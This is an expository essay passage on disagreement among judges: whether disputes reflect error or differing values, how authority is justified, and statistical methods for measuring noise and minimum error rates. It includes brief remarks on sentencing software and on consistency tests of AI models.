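This standard does not have to be an objective moral truth, because agreed criteria are enough. Kornhauser and Sager gave the example of an informal basketball game in a Manhattan park. People invented the rules, but a spectator can still be right or wrong about the score. In a contested decision, though, people disagree about the criteria. Suppose judges must choose between a sentence of four years and one of six, and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing four. The majority of 101 judges will almost always choose four years, which is right if desert matters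 most and favours four, but wrong if public safety matters most and favours six.

The judges' independence matters too. If all 101 judges follow the same textbook, and the textbook has a 60 per cent chance of being right, their unanimous verdict also has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Discussion can help judges notice arguments they had missed, but Kornhauser and Sager pointed out that it also puts pressure on them to conform, which can suppress good ideas as well as bad ones.

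A panel can also be useful without being accurate in this sense. A film studio might show two endings to small audiences to learn which one the public would prefer. Similarly, a court could ask a few senior judges for a sentence to estimate what the whole judiciary would give. Kornhauser and Sager called success at this kind of estimate "fit". A trial judge who agrees with such a panel has learned that her sentence is normal, which may be useful to know even if normal sentences are too long.

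### How much does agreement add?

If there is an independent standard, we can calculate how much agreement with an authority should count. Suppose a trial judge chooses between two sentences and is right 60 per cent of the time. An authority considers the same cases, and its mistakes are independent of hers.

| How often the authority is right | Chance that the judge is right if it agrees with her | Chance that she is right if it disagrees |
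|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 27% |

If a decision-maker is right 60 per cent of the time and an authority is right 80 per cent of the time, both are right in 48 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 8 per cent (0.4 × 0.2). When they agree, she is therefore right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86 per cent. If the authority is right only half the time, its agreement doesn't change the chance that she is right, and if it is right less often than that, its agreement lowers the chance. This also fits Jackson's remark about reversals, because when a higher court is only as accurate as the lower court it overrules, each is equally likely to have been right.

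All of this fails if the judge learned to sentence by copying the authority. She will then repeat its mistakes, and her agreement will mostly show that she copied it well. People who train AI systems on human verdicts face the same problem.

To use the table, someone has to know how often the authority is right. The philosopher Michael Cholbi described why this is hard to know about moral experts in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). If you need a moral expert's advice, you probably can't easily tell whether her moral judgments are right, so you can't easily tell whether she is an expert. Surgeons are easier to assess, because a patient who can't perform surgery can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients recovered.

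People can still look for indirect signs of good judgment, such as whether an adviser knows the facts, reasons consistently, has nothing to gain, and explains her conclusions well. But someone could meet all these conditions and still give the wrong weight to deterrence. People could also test her on cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to imprison a man for someone else's crime. This would rule out a terrible adviser, but nearly every serious candidate would pass, so it would not help much in choosing between a judge who favours four years for the burglar and one who favours six.

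The philosopher Sarah McGrath has compared moral experts with weather forecasters. Anyone can check a forecast of rain by looking out of the window the next day, without knowing any meteorology. Moral judgments have no similar independent check. We can compare them with our own moral judgments or those of someone we trust, but then we have to ask why those are reliable. A reader who rates newspaper columnists by how often their moral views seem right to her will probably conclude that the best ones are those who share her values. Some people may still be better than others at judging what a burglar deserves, even if nobody can prove it to people who disagree with them.

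### Who gets to settle it?

Courts have to decide cases whether or not anyone can verify the answers. This raises the question of why other people should accept an authority's ruling. They might have reason to accept it even if it is mistaken.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz influentially argued that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. A tax accountant, for example, may comply with the law more often by following her firm's senior partner on a difficult rule than by relying on her own reading. Raz also thought that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it was based on. Someone who takes a dispute to an arbitrator and then treats the ruling as just another consideration to weigh has missed the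 point of arbitration.

The need for consistency can justify following an authority without knowing that its answers are correct. A judge has a reason to treat similar burglars alike, but she can't match her sentences to those of colleagues she has never met. If they all follow the same guidelines, they can sentence similar burglars more consistently than they could on their own, even if the guidelines recommend sentences that are too long.

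Raz's account also allows that authorities can lose their force when they make clear mistakes, which he distinguished from large ones. If a long column of numbers contains a single decimal fraction, a whole-number total is obviously wrong, though the error may be small. A total might also be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they add up the column again. A sentence of fifty years for the burglar would be a clear mistake in this sense. To show that five years was a mistake, someone would have to repeat the whole argument about desert and deterrence, which the authority was supposed to make unnecessary.

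But people who disagree about values will also disagree about whether a given authority meets Raz's condition. Suppose a panel of judges cares mainly about preventing crime. Someone with the same priorities may well do better by following the panel, but someone who thinks that punishment should depend only on desert will do worse, by her own standards, each time the panel adds a year to a sentence for public safety.

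David Estlund has a different objection to rule by those who know best. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argued that being right about what other people should do does not entitle someone to order them to do it. A neighbour who knows more than you about nutrition can give you good advice, but she isn't entitled to plan your meals. Raz could reply that his condition describes only the normal case, and that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. That reply answers the neighbour example, but it helps less with prison sentences, because the state will impose somebody's view on the burglar in any case.

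Estlund thought that fairness was not enough either, because a coin toss is also fair. He argued that democratic decisions have authority because they come from a procedure that tends to do better than chance at reaching good decisions, and because every reasonable, or "qualified", point of view can accept it. Not every opinion that people hold has to count as qualified. On this account, a citizen who loses a vote should usually obey the law, but she does not have to conclude that she was wrong. He compared this with a jury trial, where a jailer should not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks that a properly conducted trial reached the wrong verdict.

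Judging whether a vote does "better than chance" again requires a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. Estlund tried to find one that nearly everyone accepts, by asking whether a procedure helps a society avoid disasters such as famine, genocide and economic collapse. These are plausible tests of a political system, and people can check some of the results, but they couldn't use them to tell whether its courts should give the burglar four years or five.

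### When a panel has no single view

It can also be unclear what the authority's verdict is. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) gives the example of three judges who have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
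|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's reasoning is valid. Two of the three think there was a contract, and two think there was a breach, so if the court votes on each issue, the defendant is liable. But two of the three think he is not liable, so if the court votes on the outcome, he wins. Kornhauser and Sager call this the *doctrinal paradox*. A student who reads all three opinions and says the defendant is liable agrees with the panel if it votes on each issue, but disagrees with it if it votes on the outcome.

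Conversely, a group can support a conclusion while rejecting every reason for it. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a group voting on whether to relax a law restricting abortion. One third think the law violates gender equality, another third think it violates personal autonomy, and the last third support it. Two thirds therefore want to relax the law, even though two thirds reject each reason for doing so. A sentencing panel could easily split the same way. One judge might want to imprison the burglar because he deserves it, and another only because he is dangerous, while the third accepts neither reason. The panel would choose prison by two votes to one while rejecting each reason for it by the same margin. Anyone who wanted to use the panel's decision as ground truth for similar cases would not know whether to copy its conclusion or its views about desert and danger.

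This matters less when people are only expressing preferences. In another of their examples, three friends choose a restaurant. Two prefer a French bistro, one for its food and the other because it is nearby, and the third prefers a rib restaurant for its food. If the friends voted first on what should matter and then on which food was better, quality would win the first vote and the rib restaurant would win the second. But they have no reason to vote this way, because two of them want the bistro and don't have to defend their reasons.

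Kornhauser and Sager doubt that any general rule is right about whether a court should vote on the result or on the reasons for it. The argument for always voting on the reasons is that they justify the result. But if a judge is 70 per cent sure that there was a contract and, independently, 70 per cent sure that there was a breach, she should be only 49 per cent sure that both are true. She could therefore vote yes on each issue while thinking that the defendant is probably not liable.

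They also cite the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who showed that voting on outcomes avoids false positives at least as well as voting on reasons does, while voting on reasons avoids false negatives at least as well as voting on outcomes does. In the contract case, a false positive means holding the defendant liable when he is not, and a false negative means finding him not liable when he is. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each issue, and all their mistakes are independent.

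| What really happened | Chance of finding him liable if they vote on each issue | Chance if they vote on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Voting on each issue better protects people whose contracts really were broken, while voting on the outcome better protects defendants who did nothing wrong. Even someone who knew exactly how accurate the judges were would have to decide which kind of mistake was worse before saying which method was better. Choosing how to count the votes therefore involves a value judgment, much as choosing the weights in the lung score does.

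Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, proposed that when the paradox arises, the judges should discuss it and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, considering such things as how serious the consequences are, whether the issues are independent, and whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more. This would at least make them defend a choice that they might otherwise make without noticing. But the judges know that the defendant will lose if the court votes on each issue and win if it votes on the outcome. If each supports the method that leads to the result she favours, the other two will outvote Judge 1 and choose to vote on the outcome, repeating the original disagreement.

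### Who chooses the authority?

Using an authority's verdict as ground truth for a contested decision moves the dispute to the choice of authority. Suppose five judges would sentence a burglar to two, three, four, five and six years. An official picks three of them as the authority and treats their middle sentence as the right answer. If he picks the three most lenient judges, that answer is three years, and if he picks the three harshest, it is five. He could reasonably say that he left the decision to experienced judges, but he would have had a large part in making it.

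People who distrust the official could ask a commission to pick the judges instead. They would then have to agree on who should sit on the commission, and those who wanted shorter sentences would have good reason to care who was chosen. If another body chose the commission, people would have to agree on who should sit on that body too.

The choice of voting rule leads to a similar regress. In *Five to Four* (2014), Waldron asked why courts decide important questions about rights by bare majorities. Defenders of majority voting in a democracy usually say that it is efficient, finds the best answer, or treats citizens as political equals. Waldron doubted that these arguments could justify the practice among judges. Tossing a coin would be quicker than voting, and giving a few appointed judges one vote each doesn't give every citizen an equal say. A court could vote on whether to keep using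 majorities, but it would need some rule for counting that vote.

In practice, people eventually accept some authority. Hobbes thought that the parties to a dispute had to choose their arbitrator "by their own accord", and two merchants can often do this, especially if neither knows how the arbitrator will rule. But the burglar did not choose his judge, and people who know that a particular judge is lenient will support or oppose her for that reason. In most countries a constitution or a long tradition determines who appoints judges, and most people accept it without having agreed on what sentences the judges should pass. That gives them a reason to accept the court's rulings rather than come to blows, but it does not give someone who thinks the court is too harsh a reason to change her mind.

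Estlund's appeal to agreement also leads to the same regress. His account relies on what all qualified points of view can accept, so someone has to decide which points of view are qualified. If the people who hold those views decide, an excluded group can ask who qualified them. Estlund recognised this, and argued that defenders of a theory like his must at some point claim that it is true as well as acceptable. That is an honest place to stop, but people who reject the claim will see it as another contested verdict.

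People can also disagree about who should collect the facts. Two political parties might each distrust the official the other chose to count a town's burglaries. But householders know whether somebody broke into their homes, so a survey of a few thousand householders could reveal that the official had reported only half the burglaries. The survey could also ask whether four years was the right sentence, but the answers would be the verdicts of another authority.

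## Can data show whether a disagreement is error or a dispute over values?

Two judges may give the same burglar different sentences because they want different things from punishment, or because one of them skipped a page of his file. Researchers cannot tell which from a single pair of sentences, but with many decisions by many judges they can look for patterns, such as whether the same judges are always harsh. Differences in values explain some of these patterns better than mistakes do.

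### The same sixteen offenders

In the autumn of 1979, interviewers visited American federal judges and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. The judges learned seven facts about each one, including his age, his record, whether he had robbed a bank or committed fraud, and whether he had led the crime or followed others. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. The average prison term was seven years, but judges gave the same offender widely different sentences.

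Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) used this study in *Noise* as an example of a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases separately. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in those judgments. For a typical case, the standard deviation of the sentences was 3.4 years. If the sentences follow a bell curve, those given by two randomly chosen judges differ by 3.8 years on average (1.128 times the standard deviation).

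Part of the variation is *level noise*, which arises because some judges are harsher than others in general. The rest is *pattern noise*, which arises because judges react differently to particular cases. In the book's illustration, one judge's sentences average five years, two years below the overall average. The average sentence for one of the cases is 3.7 years, so a judge who was simply two years more lenient than everyone else would give 1.7. This judge gives four. The two parts combine as squares:

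system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Total noise, called system noise, was 3.4 years. Level noise was 2.4 years, so pattern noise was √(3.4² − 2.4²), or about 2.4 years.

Some pattern noise is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or a good mood. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge about each offender only once, so nobody knows how much occasion noise there was. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that there was little, because experienced judges have settled views. But experts can be inconsistent. When the judges at a major American wine competition tasted the same wines twice, they gave the same score both times to only 18 per cent of them.

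| Source of variation | Size | How values could cause it | How mistakes could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General severity (level noise) | 2.4 years | A judge cares more about deterrence than her colleagues do | She overestimates how well prison deters |
| Reactions to particular cases (pattern noise) | About 2.4 years | She thinks fraud is as serious as robbery | A defendant reminds her of someone she dislikes |
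| Passing influences (occasion noise) | Not measured, but included in pattern noise | She is torn between two purposes | She is tired |

### Purposes and beliefs

Occasion noise is the hardest kind of noise to defend as a difference in values. If a judge would give a burglar four years on Monday and six on Friday, though neither the facts nor her values had changed, at least one of those sentences probably conflicts with her own standards. Her standards might allow both, however, for example if the two sentences were on a par.

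There is better evidence that values affect the other two parts. The interviewers asked the judges to name the main purpose of some of their sentences. One case involved a young man with no record who had followed others into a bank robbery in which someone was badly hurt. Of the judges asked about him, 39 per cent mainly wanted to deter other people, 25 per cent to reform him, 18 per cent to deter him from offending again, 10 per cent to give him what he deserved, and 8 per cent to keep him off the streets. In about half of the 16 cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest prison terms, and those who wanted to reform him usually gave the shortest. The judges named these purposes after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a purpose to fit the sentence.

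Judges also reacted differently to the type of crime. Clancy and colleagues attributed 23 per cent of the variation in prison terms to judges weighing particular features of a case differently, and half of that came from how they weighed whether the crime was robbery or fraud. This looks like a dispute about how bad white-collar crime is. The law at the time did little to settle such disputes. Until the 1970s, according to *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, American judges were free to adopt their own theory of punishment, so a judge who cared mainly about rehabilitation was not making a legal error.

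But some of what looks like a difference in values may be a difference in beliefs. Among 116 of the judges, opinions and backgrounds accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in average sentence length. The importance judges attached to incapacitation and to deterring others accounted for 8 percentage points, and whether they were liberal or conservative for 3.5. Their beliefs about how well the system reformed offenders and deterred them from reoffending accounted for 12. A belief that prison reforms burglars can be wrong, so full information would probably have brought these judges closer together. The figures for individual factors depend on the order in which the researchers added them to the analysis.

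An earlier study suggests that settling specific disputes might not help much. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 judges identical cases. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of the issues, but this had no noticeable effect on how much their sentences varied. However, the U.S. Sentencing Commission later noted that some of the judges were fairly lenient with drug traffickers and harsher with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. A judge's general sense of which crimes are worst may matter more than her position on any one issue.

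Busy judges may not think hard about the imaginary offenders in these studies. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoided this problem by using a Polish exam that affected the candidates' careers. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of more than 100 pages, sentence the offender and justify the sentence. According to Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, 54 per cent gave one offender a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. Carelessness is a poor explanation for differences this large when the candidates had so much at stake. But each candidate sentenced only one offender, so we can't tell whether a harsh candidate was harsh in general or only about that crime.

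### Checking one judge against another

Real decisions can also provide evidence of mistakes. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canada's Federal Court, where one judge decides whether a rejected refugee claimant has an arguable case. If so, the claimant gets a full hearing, which may be before a different judge. The court assigns judges roughly at random. If two first-round judges let through the same share of claimants, but one judge's claimants win more often at the full hearing, that judge was probably better at recognising strong cases.

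*Inconsistency* is the probability that two deciders would decide the same randomly chosen case differently. Norris estimated it at 13.2 per cent for judges who approve the same share of claimants. The judges reject most claimants, so this rate is high relative to the share they approve. His figures imply that if a judge approved about 115 claimants out of 1,000, an equally lenient colleague would reject 66 of those 115 and approve 66 others.

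Norris thought that mistakes in assessing the cases explained this better than ideology did, though he called the evidence only suggestive. Judges in their first five years were less consistent when the court was busy, and a heavy workload is more likely to make judges overlook things than to change their values. Judges also became much more consistent during their first year, which could mean that they made fewer mistakes or that they picked up their colleagues' values. Norris's model also gives each case a single true strength, so two judges who disagreed about what makes a case strong would appear to be making errors.

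### Agreeing on the wrong sentence

To measure noise in sentencing, Kahneman and colleagues treated the average of the 208 sentences as the just one. They acknowledged that it might not be, and that a judge who departs from it may be correcting an injustice.

In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg (2023) argued that this possibility undermines a popular case for sentencing software. Vincent Chiao had proposed showing judges a prediction, based on past cases, of the sentence their colleagues would typically give. Ryberg accepted that this might draw sentences closer to the average, but denied that it would clearly be an improvement if the average was unjust. Many philosophers who think punishment should match desert believe that courts punish many crimes much too severely. On their view, the software would reduce disparity partly by persuading lenient judges to punish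 too severely as well.

Suppose two identical burglars get two years and six years, and the software leads their judges to give both four. If four years is just, two mistakes have disappeared. If two years is just, one burglar used to get the right sentence and the other got four years too many. Now each gets two years too many, so the total excess is still four years.

Statisticians usually measure error differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies Kahneman and colleagues' ideas to radiotherapy, gives the standard equation:

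mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If two years is just, the mean squared error falls from (0² + 4²)/2 = 8 to (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. By this measure, reducing noise always helps as long as it doesn't increase the bias. But squaring the errors assumes it is worse to give one man four extra years than two men two extra years each. That may well be right, and people who value equal treatment for its own sake have another reason to prefer equal sentences. Someone who mainly wants to minimise the number of people punished too much would prefer the original sentences, because only one burglar was punished too much.

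### One true answer per case

A more sophisticated method than averaging estimates how accurate each person is and gives the more accurate ones more influence. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do this when nobody knows the right answers, and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients before surgery. Their model assumes that each case has one true label, that each rater's chance of giving any particular label depends only on the true label, and that raters make their mistakes independently.

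A computer starts by treating the share of raters who chose a label as the probability that the label is true. It uses those probabilities to estimate each rater's accuracy, then recalculates them, giving more weight to accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. This is a sensible way to find out which doctors are good at detecting an illness.

The model can be very misleading when people disagree about values. Suppose ten judges choose between prison and a clinic for 100 offenders. Six of them care most about protecting the public and four care most about rehabilitation, and all ten apply their own values perfectly. The two camps agree about 50 offenders and disagree about the other 50. The table shows the results from a simplified version of the model, which gives each judge a single accuracy figure.

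| | Accuracy of the six | Accuracy of the four | Probability that the six are right in a disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not yet estimated | Not yet estimated | 60% |
| After one round | 80% | 70% | 99.3% |
| End | 100% | 50% | Almost 100% |

In the first round, the six judges are certainly right in half the cases and have a 60 per cent chance of being right in the rest, so their overall accuracy is 80 per cent. The odds that they are right in a disputed case are then (0.8/0.2)⁶ × (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 138 to 1. By the model's final estimates, the majority in a 60–40 split is almost certainly right and the four judges are no more accurate than a coin toss.

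If two people who favoured rehabilitation replaced two of the six judges, the result would reverse, even though nothing about the offenders had changed. The same can happen when developers use this kind of model to combine the opinions of people who grade an AI system.

The data contain a clue that the model is wrong. If the four judges were tossing coins, all four would agree in only about one case in eight, but they agree in all 100.

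### Testing for a shared answer key

*Cultural consensus theory* uses this kind of clue. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published it in 1986 for researchers who ask people about their own culture without knowing the right answers themselves. Weller had found that women in Guatemala agreed much more about which diseases were contagious than about which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. Researchers who recorded only the most popular answer to each question could easily have missed this difference.

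The theory supposes that person *i* knows the answer to a question with probability *D*ᵢ, called her competence, and otherwise guesses among *L* possible answers. Two people can give the same answer because they both know it or because of a lucky guess. The probability that they match is

*M*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

Researchers can observe how often people match, so they can work backwards:

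*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*L* × *M*ᵢⱼ − 1)/(*L* − 1)

If two equally competent people agree on 74.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the product of their competences is 0.49, so each knows about 70 per cent of the answers. But this is only true if both are trying to give the same set of answers.

To test that assumption, researchers put the products for every pair of people into a grid and break the grid into separate patterns of agreement. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. As a rule of thumb, researchers accept that there is a single answer key if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second largest and nobody has negative competence.

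The ten judges fail this test. Two judges in the same camp always match and score 1, while two in different camps match half the time and score (2 × 0.5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0. If each judge also scores 1 with herself, the grid splits into a block of six and a block of four. The two largest eigenvalues are 6 and 4, a ratio of only 1.5, so the researchers should reject the idea of a single key.

The test can also miss a dispute. Suppose the same two camps agree about 80 of the 100 offenders. Judges in different camps now score 0.6 with each other, and the two largest eigenvalues are about 8.1 and 1.9, a ratio of more than 4. Researchers who followed the rule of thumb would conclude that all ten judges shared one answer key. They would rate the four judges as less competent than the six and side with the six on the remaining 20 offenders. Those may be the cases people most wanted help with.

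### When a correct minority wins

Another way to investigate a disagreement is to let people argue and see who changes their mind. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who spent decades studying which members of a group prevail, distinguished *intellective* tasks, such as algebra problems, where people can show that an answer is correct, from *judgmental* tasks, such as matters of ethics or taste, where they can't.

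In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics for solving the problem.
2. There is enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one.
4. A member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to explain it to the others.

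The more demonstrable the answer, the fewer correct members a group needs. Laughlin found that one was generally enough for mathematical problems, while two were usually necessary for vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, because other people might not believe one person on her own. On judgmental tasks, groups tended to adopt whatever the majority favoured. This makes a big difference to a group's chances. Suppose each of five people has a 20 per cent chance of finding the answer alone:

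| Correct members needed | Chance that the group gets it right |
|---|---|
| One | 67% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three (a majority) | 6% |

A well-known logic puzzle shows how powerful a good explanation can be. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number. Most people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of this puzzle in 1998, 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups.

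Groups don't always do as well as their best member might alone. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked people to work out hidden rules from examples. Groups of four rejected implausible rules as well as the best of four people working alone, but found the correct rule only as well as the second best.

In 1975 James Davis and colleagues found that a two-thirds majority rule best explained the verdicts of mock juries in a rape case. The jurors were deciding a question of fact, but none of them could prove the answer to the others.

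A majority's success therefore doesn't show that people disagree about values. It helps to ask which of Laughlin's conditions is missing. The two doctors arguing over a patient's chest pain share a system for diagnosing it but lack information that a scan could supply. The two judges arguing over the burglar's four years may have all the information but no agreed system for weighing desert against deterrence. The lack of an agreed system is a good reason to call their dispute contested, but somebody has to infer it from what the judges say to each other, because the votes would look much the same in both disputes.

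### Camps over facts

People can agree because they share a bias. If all ten judges add a year to the sentences of black defendants, they will match one another perfectly, and both statistical models will count the extra year as part of the true answer. Discussion might not reduce the bias. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) concluded that there is no general rule about whether groups are more or less biased than individuals. It depends on factors such as group size, the type of bias and how the group reaches its decision.

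People can also split into camps over a question of fact. Suppose six doctors learned at one hospital that a certain shadow on a scan is a tumour, and four learned at another that it is harmless scar tissue. Their answers could produce the same eigenvalues as the judges' did, 6 and 4. But a biopsy would show which hospital was wrong, and the four doctors might be right about every patient.

To learn more, researchers could ask judges to sentence the same set of burglars, then give them all the same figures on how many burglaries each sentence would prevent and see how far the gap between their sentences shrank. They could also present the cases again a few months later, with the details disguised, to see how often judges changed their own sentences. If two judges accepted the figures and were consistent across both rounds, but still differed by two years, a dispute over values would be the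 most likely explanation, though one of them could also have repeated a mistake.

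## What can be checked when no answer is agreed?

Two judges who want different things from punishment may never agree on the right sentence for a burglar, so nobody can score them against an answer both accept. People can still prove that a court makes mistakes without knowing which decisions are mistaken, catch a judge deciding the same case in two different ways, or check whether a decision follows from the written rules.

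### Mistakes that somebody must have made

In most trial courts, one judge hears each case, so nobody sees how another judge would have decided it. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) showed what researchers can still learn from how often each judge says yes, if the court assigns cases at random.

Equal rates show very little, because two judges who each rule for the plaintiff in half of their cases might agree about every case, disagree about every case, or both be deciding at random. Unequal rates are more informative because they set a minimum on how often the judges disagree. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side in 29 per cent of cases and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did so in 62 per cent. If she had joined him in all his liberal votes, they would still have disagreed in 33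 per cent of cases (62 − 29), the minimum possible. If they had never cast a liberal vote in the same case, they would have disagreed in 91 per cent (62 + 29), the maximum.

If two judges decide the same cases and say yes at rates *a* and *b*, they must disagree in at least |*a* − *b*| of them. They can disagree in at most *a* + *b* or 2 − (*a* + *b*), whichever is smaller. The second limit is smaller when the rates add up to more than 1. For example, judges with rates of 80 and 90 per cent can disagree in at most 30 per cent of cases.

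If the law requires a single result in every case, then exactly one of Thomas and Ginsburg is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagree in at least 33 cases out of 100, so they make at least 33 errors between them, an average of 16.5 each. The true figure could be much higher, because they could also both be wrong when they agree.

If a share *d* of the cases is indeterminate, the two justices could disagree about all of those without either making an error. That leaves at least 33% − *d* of cases in which one of them is wrong, so

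average error ≥ (33% − *d*)/2

| Share of cases that are indeterminate | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 6.5% |
| 33% or more | 0% |

Fischman's own method is different but gives the same results. If the law requires a yes in a share *p* of cases and leaves a share *d* open, a judge who never errs says yes in between *p* and *p* + *d* of the cases. A judge whose rate of yes votes is outside that range is wrong in at least the share of cases that separates the rate from the range. If *p* is 35 per cent and *d* is 20 per cent, the range runs from 35 to 55 per cent. Thomas is 6 points below it and Ginsburg is 7 points above, an average of 6.5. With *d* at 20 per cent, no other value of *p* gives a lower average.

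Fischman plots the lowest possible error rate against every value of *d* and calls this an indeterminacy-error curve. For the two justices, it is a straight line that falls from 16.5 per cent to zero. He also draws it for an imaginary court whose seven judges say yes in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of cases. If every case has a right answer, the average error is lowest when the correct rate is the middle judge's, 30 per cent. The other judges are then off by 20, 10, 5, 5, 20 and 30 points, so the average error is at least 12.9 per cent. The seven judges can't all be free of error unless at least half the cases are indeterminate, because the most lenient and harshest judges are 50 points apart.

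All nine justices normally hear the same cases, so Fischman could also look up how often Thomas and Ginsburg actually disagreed, which was 41 per cent of the time. If every case has a right answer, that figure raises their lowest possible average error to 20.5 per cent. Researchers who compare two computer programs can always measure disagreement directly, since both programs can decide the same cases.

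### One judge at 89 per cent, another at 2

In a conference draft of the article, Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought before New York's immigration court in 2003. One judge granted 89 per cent of the claims they heard, and another 2 per cent. The other judges' grant rates were spread fairly evenly between these two, so a few outliers could not account for the variation.

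Fischman estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a randomly chosen claim between 29 and 52 per cent of the time. If every claim had one correct result, the judges decided at least 20 per cent of them wrongly. If a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, they still decided at least 10 per cent wrongly. They could have made no errors only if at least 84 per cent of the claims were indeterminate. Fischman noted that he had not yet corrected a problem in how he calculated the statistical uncertainty, though he expected the correction to change little.

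This result is strong because it holds for people with very different views of the law. If nearly every case has a right answer, as followers of Dworkin think, the court got at least one claim in five wrong. Anyone who thinks these judges never erred has to accept that the law left more than four claims in five open. But some of the errors may have been about facts rather than values, since judges had to decide whether applicants' accounts of persecution were true.

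The method can't identify which decisions were wrong or which judges made them. The judge who granted 2 per cent of claims may have been the only one applying the law correctly, in which case the court's error rate was far above the minimum.

Fischman also warns against treating inconsistency as a measure of error. Suppose a court's two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so their inconsistency is zero. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree about every case. Inconsistency rises to 67 per cent, while the error rate falls from 100 per cent to 67. An official who cared only about consistency would therefore want to remove the new judge.

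In *Empirical Doctrine* (2015), the legal scholar Jessie Allen says it is a mistake to try to measure how far the law determines results. Allen accepts that researchers can observe whether judges pay attention to legal rules and how predictable their decisions are. But lawyers might predict a decision perfectly because they know the judge's politics. To find out whether the rules required that decision, a researcher would first have to adopt a standard of legal correctness, and Allen argues that any standard suitable for such a test would conflict with basic features of law.

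This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found that 20 per cent of cases are indeterminate. It weakens Fischman's argument much less, because he agrees that nobody can measure indeterminacy by itself. He asks readers to supply their own value of *d* and tells them how much error they must then accept. His conclusions would fail only if it never made sense to say that the law requires a particular result.

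Few people believe that the law leaves every case open. Lawrence Solum argued in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) that some cases are easy. If the first paragraph of his abstract does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, Vidal could not correctly win a slander suit over it. But people seldom litigate cases that easy, so a very large share of the cases that reach a judge could be indeterminate even if the law clearly settles most of the disputes people might have.

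### Changing details that shouldn't matter

Software testers often don't know what answer a program should give, so they change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. They call this *metamorphic testing*. A chess program may play far better than any human, but a beginner knows that rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns if neither side can castle. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found rare positions in which a rotation or reflection drastically changed a leading program's estimate of who would win.

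They also tested bail decisions, using the Florida records that ProPublica had collected for its study of COMPAS. They gave the records of 1,560 people to GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, and asked whether each person should get bail. Then they altered the records, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing a misdemeanour to a felony. For 78 people, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

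Fluri and colleagues assume that each case has a correct answer that nobody knows. If a defendant is refused bail but would be granted it with an extra felony on his record, they conclude that at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. That doesn't follow if the cases are indeterminate, because the law might permit a judge to grant or refuse bail on either record. But the pair of decisions would still be very hard to defend. People who disagree about how dangerous someone must be before a court locks him up can agree that an extra felony is no reason to release him.

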